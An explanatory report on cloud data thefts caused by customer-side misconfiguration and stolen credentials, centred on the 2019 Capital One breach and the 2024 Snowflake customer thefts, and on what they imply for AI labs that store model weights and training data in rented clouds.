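# Cloud breaches caused by customer misconfiguration and stolen credentials, and what they mean for AI labs' weights and training data

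## Who secures what in a rented cloud

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage and software from a company that runs them in its own data centres. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and their customers include many of the companies that train large AI models. In some of the best-known data thefts of recent years, attackers took data from these clouds without breaking the provider's own defences. They stole records from the bank Capital One in 2019, and from customers of the data-storage company Snowflake in 2024, through settings, accounts and permissions that the customers controlled. Other organisations have left stored files open to anyone who had the address. AI companies have had the same kinds of incidents since 2023. Their cloud storage holds training data and weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model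 and let anyone who copies them run it.

Cloud providers and their customers divide security duties under what providers call shared responsibility. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon secures everything from the software that runs its machines down to the buildings that house them, and the customer secures what it puts on those machines and controls who can access it.

Storage is the simplest example. A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service, such as Amazon's S3, and is reached over the internet by authorised requests. The provider guards the disk and maintains the storage software, while the customer decides who may read the bucket. If the customer makes the bucket public, the software will send the files to anyone who requests them, even though nothing has gone wrong on the provider's side. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned customers in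 *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) that cloud platforms "do what they're told", without anyone at the provider reviewing each instruction.

The customer is always responsible for securing its data, accounts and access rules. Its other duties depend on the service. A customer that rents a bare server must patch the operating system and programs and configure the firewall, while a customer that rents finished software, such as email, leaves those tasks to the provider. According to the NSA, customers often assume that the provider protects more than it does. The provider is also not responsible for detecting when somebody exploits a customer's mistake, so a customer that doesn't monitor its own account may learn of a theft late or from an outsider.

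### One request, step by step

Suppose a program on a rented server needs to read one file from a bucket. The steps below are for AWS, whose permission system is called Identity and Access Management (IAM). Other providers' names and details differ, but the sequence is much the same.

The program first needs an identity, which the customer creates in its account. AWS's *How IAM works* distinguishes several kinds of identity, and two matter most here. A user is a named identity that normally belongs to one person or one program. A role is an identity that has a set of permissions and that a person or program can take on temporarily. The customer decides which identities exist and who may take on which role.

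Next the program has to prove that it may act as that identity by presenting a credential, which can be a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that software uses in place of a password). The customer largely decides how long the credential works and where it is stored.

The request then goes to the storage service. It includes the credential, the action requested (reading), the name of the file, and details such as the time and the network address the request came from.

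The service then checks permissions, and most of the customer's choices take effect at this step. It denies the request unless a policy allows it. Policies are written rules that the customer has attached to things in its account. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* lists the places the service checks: the policy on the user, the policy on the bucket, and access lists on the bucket or on the single file. A rule that explicitly denies the request overrides every rule that allows it. If the bucket belongs to a different customer's account, both accounts have to allow the request. A company can also set limits across all its accounts that no single team's policy can exceed, and it can attach conditions to a rule, for instance so that the rule applies only to requests from certain addresses.

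If the answer is still yes, the service sends the file. It decrypts any data that was encrypted at rest (encrypted when written to disk), as it does for every authorised request.

Throughout this sequence, the service checks a credential against a set of rules without verifying who is using it. A thief who uses the program's credential to request the same file will get it, unless the customer has written a rule that catches some difference in the circumstances. The customer can also remove the first two steps, because S3 is one of the few AWS services that accept anonymous requests. AWS notes that anyone can download a file from a publicly shared bucket without a credential.

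### Credentials that last and credentials that expire

A long-lived credential is a password, key or token that works until someone changes or revokes it. A temporary credential is a key that expires after a short period, which AWS customers can set to anywhere from a few minutes to several hours. It is usually issued to a program running under a role.

A stolen long-lived key can keep working for years. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes intruders who got into a company's systems in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022, during a security incident at a password-management firm. Temporary keys would have stopped working within a day. Long-lived keys remain in use partly because some software cannot take on a role. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* gives WordPress plugins and some outside vendors' tools as examples, and recommends temporary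 credentials nearly everywhere else.

Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, and least privilege limits what a thief can do with it. Least privilege is the principle that an identity should have no more permission than its task needs. The program in the example needs to read one file, or perhaps one folder. If its role may list and read every bucket in the account, so can anyone who steals the role's credential. In practice, customers often begin with broad permissions because narrow ones break things while a system is still changing, and AWS accepts this as a starting point. It also warns that its ready-made policies may grant more than a given customer needs, since they have to suit all customers. Customers are responsible for trimming the permissions afterwards, and they may forget because a program with too many permissions still runs normally.

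A program on a rented server gets its temporary credentials from the metadata service, an address inside the server that also provides the server's settings. Before this service existed, according to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, customers had to write keys into their programs or distribute them to servers some other way, and keys handled like that tend to leak. With the metadata service, nobody has to handle a key. New credentials become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*.

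Only software on the server itself can reach the address, which is good protection as long as outsiders cannot control that software. Some web programs fetch pages for their visitors, and a carelessly written one will fetch any address a visitor supplies, including the internal one. This kind of flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them, is called server-side request forgery. A badly configured firewall or relay in front of a website can also let outsiders reach the internal address. The outsider then receives the role's credential and, unless the customer has restricted where it works, can use it from another computer until it expires.

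### Passwords, second proofs and links

People type passwords into computers that may be infected with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions. The usual defense against a stolen password is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key.

Requiring a second proof of identity at login works well against a thief who has only the password. A thief who copies a login session, though, can sometimes skip the login, including the second proof, because the owner has already completed it. Google Cloud also reports on a criminal group that impersonated employees and got IT help desks to reset the employees' passwords and second proofs. Most programs don't give a second proof, since a program has no phone to check, and by default a program's key is enough on its own. On AWS, a bucket's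 owner can change that default with a policy that accepts only temporary credentials created with a second proof.

Another defence is a network allow list, a rule that accepts logins only from listed network addresses, such as those of the company's offices. It blocks somebody who bought a password on a criminal forum and tries it from home, but not somebody who has taken over one of the company's own servers, because that server's address is already on the list. A stricter version takes the storage off the public internet and gives it an address only inside the customer's private network. Microsoft sells this as a private endpoint. *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage* (Vallery and Devaraju, 2024), written by two managers from Microsoft's storage division, calls private endpoints critical for AI training because the datasets and weights are private.

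A signed link is a web address that itself carries permission to reach stored files. Azure's version uses a shared access signature, or SAS token. An ordinary address works only if the file is public. *Security and IAM*, from the consultancy Trek10, points out that even a user with full permission cannot open a private file by clicking on its address, because a click does not carry the user's permissions. Whoever makes a signed link chooses what it covers and when it expires. Until then, anyone who has the link can use it without logging in, and so without a second proof of identity. Signed links are a normal working tool. Vallery and Devaraju describe how customers use them to copy huge collections between regions. Customers list the files, create a narrowly scoped signed link for each, and pass the links to the destination, which fetches the files directly from the source.

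### What an AI lab keeps there

AI labs do much of this work on rented machines. Amazon says that Project Rainier, a very large cluster (a group of servers managed as one system) that Anthropic uses, is built on the same rental service that any customer can use. Labs need storage at every stage. The raw data for the largest models takes up hundreds or thousands of petabytes, according to the storage engineer Lockwood (2025) in *LLM training without a parallel file system*, and shrinks at least tenfold in cleaning. During training the lab saves checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which it can restart after a crash. Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025) reports that OpenAI writes a checkpoint to Azure every several minutes and also keeps user content there, and that a single storage account can now hold an exabyte, or a million terabytes,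 of its data. The finished weights are stored too, and every server that answers users' questions loads a copy. At ByteDance, which uses its own storage system and not a rented bucket, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks*, found that evaluation jobs in other data centres repeatedly loaded checkpoints of roughly one to ten terabytes, so quite a few programs need permission to read an unreleased model. Labs also store source code and logs, which take up little space but can contain credentials. Google Cloud mentions intruders who used stolen tokens to read code repositories, where they found further unprotected tokens for applications and databases.

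### Three routes to a stored file

An attacker who wants one of these files but cannot break into the provider's own systems can steal a program's credential. The attacker gets into a server, or manipulates its software from outside, and takes the temporary credential of the role the server runs under, as happened at Capital One. Multi-factor authentication usually doesn't prevent this, because the program doesn't use a second factor. The damage depends mostly on how much the role is allowed to read and how quickly somebody notices, since an attacker who still controls the server can fetch a new credential whenever the old one expires.

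Stealing the credential of a person or a supplier is far more common, at least among the intrusions that Google Cloud's investigators handled in late 2025. Snowflake's customers lost data to stolen passwords. Companies also routinely give outside software a standing key to their accounts, and the supplier may store hundreds of such keys in one place. In a 2025 campaign that Google Cloud describes, attackers used stolen tokens belonging to a sales tool, Salesloft's Drift, to export data in bulk from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used the tool. Giving those companies' employees hardware keys would not have prevented this.

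Sometimes an attacker needs no credential because the customer has made the bucket public, on purpose or by accident. The storage service treats each download as an authorised request, so there is no break-in to detect. Similarly, if a signed link ends up on a public web page, anyone who finds it can follow it without stealing anything, even though the link contains a token.

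## Capital One, 2019: a server's own credentials used to copy its storage

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a software engineer in Seattle, stole personal data on more than 100 million people from the American bank Capital One. Most of them had applied for its credit cards. She copied the data from the bank's AWS storage buckets using a temporary credential that belonged to one of its rented servers. She did not need to steal an employee's password or break AWS's own defences. Capital One learned of the theft almost four months later from a stranger's email.

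FBI agent Joel Martini's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) gave the fullest early account of the theft, drawing largely on what Capital One's staff had found in their logs. It does not name the technique or include some other parts of the now-standard account.

### How the copying worked

Prosecutors said Thompson wrote software that scanned AWS customers' servers for a certain firewall mistake, so she doesn't seem to have singled out Capital One. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Seattle Tech Worker Indicted* (2019), she got into the stored data of Capital One and more than 30 other organisations, including a state agency, a foreign telecommunications conglomerate and a public research university.

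Capital One's firewall was a web application firewall (WAF), a program that inspects each request from the internet to a website and passes the harmless ones on. Capital One ran it on a rented server and was responsible for its settings. Martini wrote that a misconfiguration "permitted commands to reach and be executed by that server". On the usual reading, the firewall would pass a request to any address the visitor named, including addresses that only the server should have been able to reach. If Capital One had limited the firewall to forwarding requests to the website behind it, Thompson could have gone no further.

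Her next request returned a credential for the server's role, whose name ended in "WAF-Role". In 2019 the metadata service sent such credentials to any software on the server that made one plain request, so a request the firewall relayed for an outsider looked the same as a genuine one. Capital One could have used a rule on the server itself to block the firewall from reaching the metadata service, but AWS left it to customers to think of this.

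On March 22 Thompson used the role to list the names of the bank's buckets, more than 700 in all. Without permission to list them, she would have had to guess the names of buckets to request data from them, even with a working credential.

The same day she ran a copying command several times. Martini said the command copied from the buckets that the role had permission to read, but he did not say how many there were. They included buckets with credit card applications. Later accounts put the amount copied at about 30 gigabytes, a figure Martini did not give. With narrower read permissions, Thompson would have obtained little more than a list of bucket names.

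She sent these requests from outside the bank, some through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts, and others through IPredator, a paid Swedish service that does much the same. The storage service accepted them because the credential was valid and no rule restricted where it could be used. In 2019, AWS customers could already set a bucket to refuse any request from outside the company's own network. That rule would have stopped Thompson from using the stolen credential to reach the buckets from her own computer.

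The credential expired, but that gave Capital One little protection because Thompson could get a new one through the same firewall. She listed the buckets again on April 21 and saved a file on GitHub. The file contained the server's address, the commands and the names of the buckets, so anyone who found it could have repeated the theft. Its web address included her full name.

### Discovery by email

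In June, Thompson posted a list of files on Slack, and another user pleaded with her not to go to jail. On June 18 she sent a Twitter message to someone Seattle Met's *How a Former Amazon Web Services Employee Hacked Capital One* (2023) describes as a member of the information security community. She wrote that she wanted to distribute the buckets, and that they contained Social Security numbers with full names and dates of birth.

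The recipient of that message emailed Capital One about the GitHub file on July 17, using the bank's address for outside reports of security flaws. The file had been on the site for nearly three months. Capital One's staff ran the commands and found that they still worked, so the opening Thompson used in March was still there. They also matched the names in the file to the bank's buckets, and the time on the file to an entry in their logs. Agents searched Thompson's home on July 29 and found devices with files that referred to Capital One and other possible victims.

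### What investigators stated and what others inferred

Martini did not name the cloud provider. Krebs on Security (2019), the news site of journalist Brian Krebs, identified it as Amazon from Thompson's résumé, which listed the company as the employer she had left in 2016. Nothing in the complaint suggests that she used inside access. The weaknesses she used were in a customer's settings, and a stranger could have found them with the same kind of scan.

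The complaint also doesn't mention the metadata service or server-side request forgery. Security specialists inferred both from Martini's description. Senator Ron Wyden then asked Amazon whether, to the best of its knowledge, an attacker had used server-side request forgery to reach Capital One's data. Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring software, includes his question in its *State of AWS Security*. Amazon replied only that it believed an attacker had, and it blamed the bank's firewall settings and permissions. Others have disputed that division of blame.

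The inference about the metadata service is strong, because a server's software normally gets a role's credential there. The inference about server-side request forgery is somewhat weaker, because Martini's phrase about commands that the server executed would also fit a worse flaw that let Thompson run programs on the machine. This matters when judging Amazon's later fix, which blocks many request forgeries but doesn't stop an intruder who can run programs on the server.

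### Why the firewall could read credit card applications

A web firewall may need storage to write its logs or load its rules, but it has no obvious reason to open files of credit card applications. Capital One's logs suggest that its firewall did so only during the theft. Martini described one file that Thompson copied on March 22. Between January 1 and July 20, 2019, the firewall's role opened that file only on that day. The bank also told him that the role did not ordinarily list buckets, so the firewall had worked for months without using either permission.

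Capital One has never publicly explained why the role had those permissions. Amazon told Wyden they were probably broader than the bank intended, which is plausible. Companies can look for excessive permissions by comparing what each role is allowed to do with what it has done. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) recommends AWS and Google tools that make this comparison. A review of the firewall role's logs from early 2019 would have revealed the excessive permissions before Thompson found them.

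The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), thought the problems began before that one role. It fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020 because the bank had moved significant operations to the public cloud without first establishing an effective way to assess the risks, and had been too slow to correct the deficiencies (OCC, 2020).

Khan, Kabanov and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach*, tracing failures from technical settings up through management and the board to government regulators. They argued that blaming a breach on one careless person leaves the conditions for the next one in place. Their method looks for failures of control at every level of an organisation, so it was likely to find some at each. But the OCC, which had access to the bank's internal records, also faulted decisions made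 years before Thompson's scan.

Neto, Madnick and colleagues, in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, asked why the many security standards banks must follow did not prevent the theft. Part of the answer may be that the mistakes were specific. An auditor can confirm that a bank has a firewall, keeps logs and gives each program its own role, and all of that was true of Capital One. But somebody has to test the running system to find out whether this particular firewall would relay a request to an internal address, and whether its role could open a particular bucket.

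### Why nobody noticed

Capital One's logs were detailed enough that, in July, its staff could tell which role had opened a single file and on what date. The logs also showed the firewall's role listing buckets, which it did not normally do, connecting from the addresses of an anonymity network, and opening files it had never opened before. Any of these actions could have set off an automatic alert.

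The route the data took probably helped to hide the copying. When a program outside the company requests a file from a cloud storage service, the service sends it straight to that program over the internet. Thompson's copies therefore went from AWS to her without crossing the bank's own network, so equipment monitoring traffic leaving Capital One's offices and data centres would not have detected them. The unusual behaviour of the role was a better clue than the total volume of data, because thirty gigabytes is not much for a large bank and might have gone unnoticed.

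The regulator's findings fit this picture. They include badly designed network controls and inadequate controls against data loss, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020). The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) also faulted the bank's handling of security alerts and faulted its internal auditors for missing numerous weaknesses in the cloud systems. The order does not tie any of these failings to particular days in March, so it doesn't settle whether somebody closed an alert about Thompson or no alert went off.

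### What the theft cost

Capital One said the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the records came from credit card applications and contained names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported incomes. Thompson also took some existing customers' credit scores, credit limits, balances and payment histories, and fragments of their transactions from 23 days between 2016 and 2018, according to ProSight's *Lessons from the Capital One Data Breach*.

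The most sensitive numbers made up a small share of the copied data. Martini first counted about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. Capital One's figures were somewhat higher, at about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers, plus a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. Tokenisation protected most of the other American numbers. The bank had replaced each one in the file with a stand-in value. Thompson's access also decrypted data, but it did not turn the stand-ins back into real numbers.

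Besides the $80 million fine, Capital One paid $190 million to settle a customer class action, according to Iain Thomson in The Register.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* alleged that Thompson had copied the Capital One data to her own server and used some victims' rented machines to mine cryptocurrency. In June 2022, a Seattle jury convicted her of wire fraud and several counts of computer crime, and acquitted her of identity theft. Prosecutors asked for seven years in prison. That October, Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to time served, roughly 100 days, and five years of probation, including three years of home confinement.

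The government appealed, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court voted two to one to throw out the sentence. The majority found that Lasnik had "overemphasized" Thompson's personal history and given too little weight to deterring others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Cloud Hacker's Time-Served Sentence Tossed on Appeal* (2025). The majority judges described the harm as "tens of millions of dollars in damage", CyberScoop reported. In November 2025, Lasnik imposed essentially the same sentence of time served and five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement, with 250 hours of community service. He conceded that he had explained his reasons poorly the first time, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*. He also kept an order that Thompson repay $40.7 million.

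### Amazon's new metadata service

In November 2019 AWS released IMDSv2, the second version of its metadata service. In the original version, a program could get a credential with a single request of the kind a browser sends to load a page, which is the easiest kind for an outsider to forge.

The second version requires a program to open a session first, using a type of request that browsers do not send when they load a page. The service replies with a secret token that works for at most six hours. The program must attach this token to each later request, including any request for the role's credential, in a header (a labelled line of extra information sent with the request). An outsider who can choose only the address that a server fetches cannot change the type of request or add a header, so they cannot get the token or the credential.

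Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* describes two protections AWS added for badly configured firewalls and relays. Relay programs commonly add a header recording which visitor a request came from, and the new service rejects any token request that carries it. By default, the reply containing the token can also travel only one network hop, so the network drops it if a misconfigured router or firewall tries to forward it to another machine.

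This would probably have stopped Thompson if the standard account is right and Capital One's firewall only relayed simple requests. But some request forgeries also let the outsider control the request's type and headers, which is enough to open a session like any other program. Nobody has published enough detail about the bank's firewall to rule out that kind of forgery.

The new version also cannot stop an intruder who can run a program on the server, because that program can open a session just as legitimate software does. In 2026, intruders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, obtained a server's credentials this way. Malicious code can also arrive in an ordinary software update. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through the shared code libraries most programs depend on and looks for credentials in the metadata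 service.

### How many servers enforce it

AWS kept the original version running because switching it off would have broken every program written to use it. For years, new servers accepted both kinds of request by default, which left them no safer than before because an attacker could use the old kind. To be protected, owners have to set their servers to refuse requests without a token. Microsoft's and Google's clouds already had comparable protection by default.

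Datadog has tracked enforcement across its customers' servers on AWS:

| Year | Share of AWS servers enforcing the second version |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | about half |

Tafani-Dereeper's 2025 figure is the latest, as Datadog's November 2026 edition has no new one. All the figures come from organisations that pay for monitoring software, so the share among AWS customers in general may well be lower.

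Organisations with many servers seem to have moved to the new version more slowly than those with few. In 2024 the average organisation enforced it on 47 percent of its servers, but only 32 percent of all servers enforced it, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*. Tafani-Dereeper also found that older servers lagged behind. But only 42 percent of servers newly launched in 2024 enforced the new version, so old machines were not the only cause.

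Some of the delay comes from the work of switching. Programs that still use the old kind of request will stop working once a company refuses such requests, so the company has to find them all first. AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* therefore tells customers to start by listing the servers that accept both versions and checking which of them still receive old-style requests. AWS has since added a way to set the new version as the default for all of a company's accounts at once.

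A server that still accepts old-style requests is dangerous mainly when an outsider can make it send them, and the software flaws that allow this are becoming more common. Datadog counted a median of 4 serious known vulnerabilities per cloud service in February 2026 and 16 in November, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some of these flaws let an intruder run programs on the server, and enforcing the second version would not help against those.

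A rule about where credentials work still helps when an intruder takes a credential and uses it elsewhere, as Thompson did. Tafani-Dereeper recommends limiting a server's role to the server's own private network. According to Datadog, 55 percent of organisations on AWS had some rule of this general kind in 2026, up from 40 percent a year before, though a single policy with such a condition was enough to count. Most of them attach the rule to individual buckets, and only 2.3 percent use company-wide policies that limit what all their accounts' identities may do. At the rest, a bucket created without the rule will accept a valid credential from anywhere on the internet.

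## Snowflake customers, 2024: old passwords without a second factor

In the spring of 2024 a small group of thieves copied data belonging to more than 100 companies from Snowflake, an American firm that stores and analyses other firms' data. Paige Thompson had used a badly configured firewall to get into Capital One's storage, but this group logged in with usernames and passwords that malware had copied from people's computers, in some cases more than three years earlier. The owners had never changed the passwords, and the accounts did not require a second proof of identity.

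### Why one login could open so much

Snowflake sells a data warehouse, a service where a company can combine data such as sales, customer lists and payroll from separate systems so that staff can search and analyse it together. The service runs in Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Snowflake patches the software and maintains the storage, while customers manage only their users, permissions and data.

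Customers give each person or program a username and a role, which determines the tables that user can read. Customers can keep roles narrow, but analysts tend to need access to many tables because they use a warehouse to combine them. A thief who logs in as an analyst gets the same access, along with software built for selecting and exporting millions of rows. Snowflake automatically decrypts the data for any logged-in user with permission to read it.

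*Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (Krebs, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023, criminals learned that many large companies had put huge amounts of customer data into Snowflake accounts with little protection beyond a username and password. The criminals then searched criminal markets for Snowflake passwords.

### The trade in stolen passwords

An infostealer often arrives hidden in software that a person chose to install, and it sends the passwords it copies to whoever controls the malware. Sellers package the stolen passwords as "logs", and buyers can choose from tens of millions of username and password combinations, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies 'potentially exposed' in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*. A log usually records the web address next to each password, so a buyer can pick out the logins for one service without infecting a computer.

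TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* dates the oldest of the stolen passwords to November 2020. Whoever infected a laptop that year probably had no interest in Snowflake and may have wanted bank logins or game accounts. The malware logged the Snowflake password with everything else it stole, and the password stayed on the market until someone had a use for it.

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, traced the passwords to several families of infostealer malware, including Vidar, Redline and Lumma. In several of its investigations, the malware had infected a computer that a contractor also used for games and pirated software. A company has little control over a contractor's own laptop, and a contractor with several clients may have saved the logins for all of them in one browser. AI companies that hire outside workers to prepare their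 data face the same problem.

### From the first login to the ransom demand

Mandiant's earliest evidence of the thefts dates from April 14, 2024. Prosecutors later said the thefts ran from February to October, so the group may have started before Mandiant's evidence begins.

After logging in, the thieves first checked what the account could read, according to Mandiant's (2024) guide for customers searching their own records. They listed the account's permissions, often with many requests in a row, and confirmed that the account could open a table before choosing it. They had written a program for this, which Mandiant calls Frostbite. Otherwise they used ordinary software, including Snowflake's own web page and command-line program and a commercial database manager, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. They then gathered the data they wanted into a holding area and downloaded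 it.

An analyst might legitimately do any of these things, so no single request would have looked strange. But most users return to the same few tables, and Mandiant saw "a very distinctive spike" in the number of different tables that the affected accounts opened. Snowflake keeps a year of these records by default, so customers could reconstruct a theft afterwards, and a customer watching for such spikes could have caught it in progress.

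In April, Mandiant obtained stolen database records without knowing whose they were, and later traced them to one organisation's Snowflake account, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. By May 14 it knew of several affected customers. On May 22 it contacted Snowflake and began warning victims, according to CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With 'Significant' Data Theft In Attacks*. Two days later, somebody offered data from the Spanish bank Santander for sale on a Russian-language crime forum. Snowflake disclosed the attacks on May 30.

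The thieves demanded money from many of the companies and threatened to publish their data. They also advertised the data to other criminals.

### What Mandiant established

Mandiant published its findings on June 10, 2024. TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024) quotes them at length, and the figures in them need some care.

The best-known figure, about 165 organisations, is the number of customers that Mandiant and Snowflake had notified that they were "potentially exposed". Charles Carmakal, the chief technology officer of Mandiant's consulting arm, said the hacking group had got into "over 100" customers' accounts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In 2026 the US Justice Department said the group had stolen data from at least 165 customers. Prosecutors may have had better evidence by then, or they may have reused the earlier number.

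Mandiant and Snowflake also found that at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the thieves used had "prior credential exposure", meaning that the login had leaked before the campaign. That percentage refers to user accounts, and a single company could have several. It is a minimum because investigators can only count leaks they know about. The remaining fifth of the logins probably came from infostealer logs that neither company had seen, though the thieves could have got some of them another way.

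Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. It traced every incident it handled to a customer's stolen credentials. Mandiant saw only the cases it was called in on, and it was working with Snowflake, which had an interest in that finding. But the conclusion has held up. Two years later one of the thieves pleaded guilty, and the Justice Department also described his crimes as relying on stolen customer logins.

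A thief also used a former Snowflake employee's credentials to get into that person's demonstration accounts, which Snowflake said contained nothing sensitive.

Mandiant blamed the campaign on the growing market for infostealer data and customers' failure to secure their credentials, not on "any particularly novel or sophisticated tool". It said the affected customers had lacked a second factor at login, regular password changes and a network allow list.

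### The second factor

Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped nearly all the logins to accounts that belonged to people. The thieves had bought passwords, and a password from 2020 would not have given them the code that appears on the owner's phone in 2024. A stolen login session can bypass the second factor, but only a recent infection could have given the thieves a session that had not expired.

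In 2024, Snowflake offered a second factor but let customers decide whether to require it, so Snowflake may share some of the blame. A second factor also doesn't protect accounts used by programs, and companies have many of these in a data warehouse because other software loads the data and generates reports from it.

### The password change

Many of the passwords had gone unchanged for as long as four years. Changing a password makes every stolen copy useless, including copies that criminals have already sold. Changing these would have stopped attackers from using the old logs of stolen passwords that supplied most of the logins in this campaign.

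Changing a password works less well if the computer is still infected, because the malware will copy the new password too, so the owner has to clean the machine first. The company also has to know that the password was stolen. Many of Snowflake's customers could have found out, since the logs containing their passwords were already circulating and some security firms search criminal markets for their clients' logins.

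From October 2024, Snowflake required new passwords to have at least 14 characters, up from 8, and to differ from the user's last five. Longer passwords are harder to guess, but they would have made no difference in these thefts because infostealers copy passwords of any length.

### The network allow list

An allow list would have blocked the thieves even though their passwords were correct. It is the only one of the three controls that protects both people and programs. A program that loads data every night usually connects from a fixed address, so a rule for it is easy to write.

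Limiting where people can log in from is harder because employees travel and contractors work from home. A customer that allows only its office IP addresses will lock them out unless they connect through the company's network first, which takes some effort to set up.

Any one of the three measures would have blocked most of the logins Mandiant described. Narrower permissions would not have stopped the logins, but the thieves could have copied fewer tables.

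### AT&T, Ticketmaster and Santander

AT&T lost six months of call and text records on nearly all of its customers, about 110 million people. The records showed which numbers had been in touch with each other, which is enough to reveal a good deal about a person's life even without the content of the calls and texts. AT&T paid a hacker $370,000 to delete the data, according to a Wired report that Krebs cited in 2024.

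One of the thieves acted as though copies of the stolen data had survived. In late 2024 he posted what he claimed were the call logs of Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Vice President Kamala Harris. He also tried several times to get $500,000 from AT&T, without success. A company that pays to have stolen data deleted cannot check that the thief has kept no copy. The Justice Department said that in at least one case the group came back to a victim it had already extorted and threatened to release more of the victim's data.

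The only large figure for the Ticketmaster breach comes from the thieves, who offered data on 560 million people for sale and had reason to exaggerate. Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, told US regulators that on May 20 it noticed unauthorised activity in a database hosted by another company.

The seller of the Santander data claimed it covered 30 million customers. The bank had already announced on May 14 that somebody had accessed information on customers in Chile, Spain and Uruguay, and on all its current employees and some former ones. Santander had evidently loaded staff records into its data warehouse along with customer data.

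The thieves also tried to extort the car-parts chain Advance Auto Parts, the loan marketplace LendingTree and the department store Neiman Marcus, among others. Across all the victims, the stolen data included payroll records, bank details, and passport and Social Security numbers. Prosecutors say the group took billions of records and collected just over $2.5 million in ransoms.

### The prosecutions

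Canadian police arrested Connor Moucka, a software engineer from Kitchener, Ontario, on October 30, 2024, and Canada later extradited him to the United States. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy (Krebs, 2026, *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*), and admitted stealing the AT&T records. The court set his sentencing for October 27. The identity theft charge carries at least two years in prison, and the other charges carry up to 30.

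Cameron Wagenius, who had boasted of the presidential call logs, was a serving soldier in the US Army. Federal agents arrested him in December 2024. *Army soldier sentenced for spree of attacks* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he had tried to sell stolen data to a foreign intelligence service and had searched online for information about defecting to Russia. He pleaded guilty in July 2025, and in September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to repay almost $295,000. His case went beyond the Snowflake thefts and included his part in a wider campaign against telephone companies.

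John Binns, the third man prosecutors accuse, is an American who was already under indictment for a 2021 breach at T-Mobile. He has been living in Turkey. Krebs's sources said in August 2026 that Binns had recently left a Turkish prison and become a Turkish citizen, and Turkey does not extradite its citizens.

### How Snowflake ended password-only logins

In June 2024 Snowflake said it was developing a plan to require stronger protection. The plan took more than two years to carry out and changed during that time.

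Snowflake began with new customers. For any account created from October 2024 it enforced a second factor by default for human users. Companies that had signed up earlier, including all the victims, could carry on as before. Later that year Snowflake promised to block password-only logins altogether by November 2025. It then moved the final date to August 2026 and, in October 2025, moved it again to October 2026, saying that customers had found the original stages too complicated. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* has the revised timetable:

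| Period | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone who logs in to Snowflake's web page with a password needs a second factor |
| May to July 2026 | New human users need one in every program, and new programs' accounts cannot use passwords |
| August to October 2026 | Both rules extend to all existing users |

The first stage left a large gap because it covered only Snowflake's own web page. People could still connect with just a password from other software, such as the tools analysts use for charts and reports. The 2024 thieves had used a database manager and a command-line program as well as the web page. In early 2026, someone with an old stolen password could still have got into many accounts through such software, unless the customers had blocked this themselves.

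Much of the delay came from software that customers had built over the years to log in to Snowflake with a stored password. All of it would fail on the day Snowflake stopped accepting passwords. Keboola, whose data-processing software connects to Snowflake, warned its customers that the last stage would reach them from September 7, 2026. Keboola's *Action Required* lists older workspaces and settings that would stop working.

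Under Snowflake's timetable, ordinary accounts should have come under the new rules by the end of October 2026. Trial accounts can still use a password alone, and so can reader accounts, which companies use to share data with outsiders who are not Snowflake customers. Snowflake's *Feb 12, 2026* (2026) also announced a tool that lets customers extend their deadlines, so some may have switched later than the table suggests.

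The new rules should make old stolen passwords much less useful, but they do less to protect the credentials that programs use. Snowflake's preferred replacement for passwords lets a program prove its identity through the cloud it runs in, so nobody has to store a secret. Many programs instead use a cryptographic key, which is stronger than a password but is still a long-lived credential, and an infostealer can copy the key file from the computer that stores it.

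### Snowflake logins in other companies' records

Carmakal warned in June 2024 that this group and others would try the same method on other online services. The 2025 thefts through the sales tool Drift were a variation, using tokens stolen from a supplier instead of passwords bought on a market. Those thefts also put Snowflake's customers at risk again. Google Cloud advised victims to search the exposed Salesforce records for Snowflake credentials, AWS keys and any passwords.

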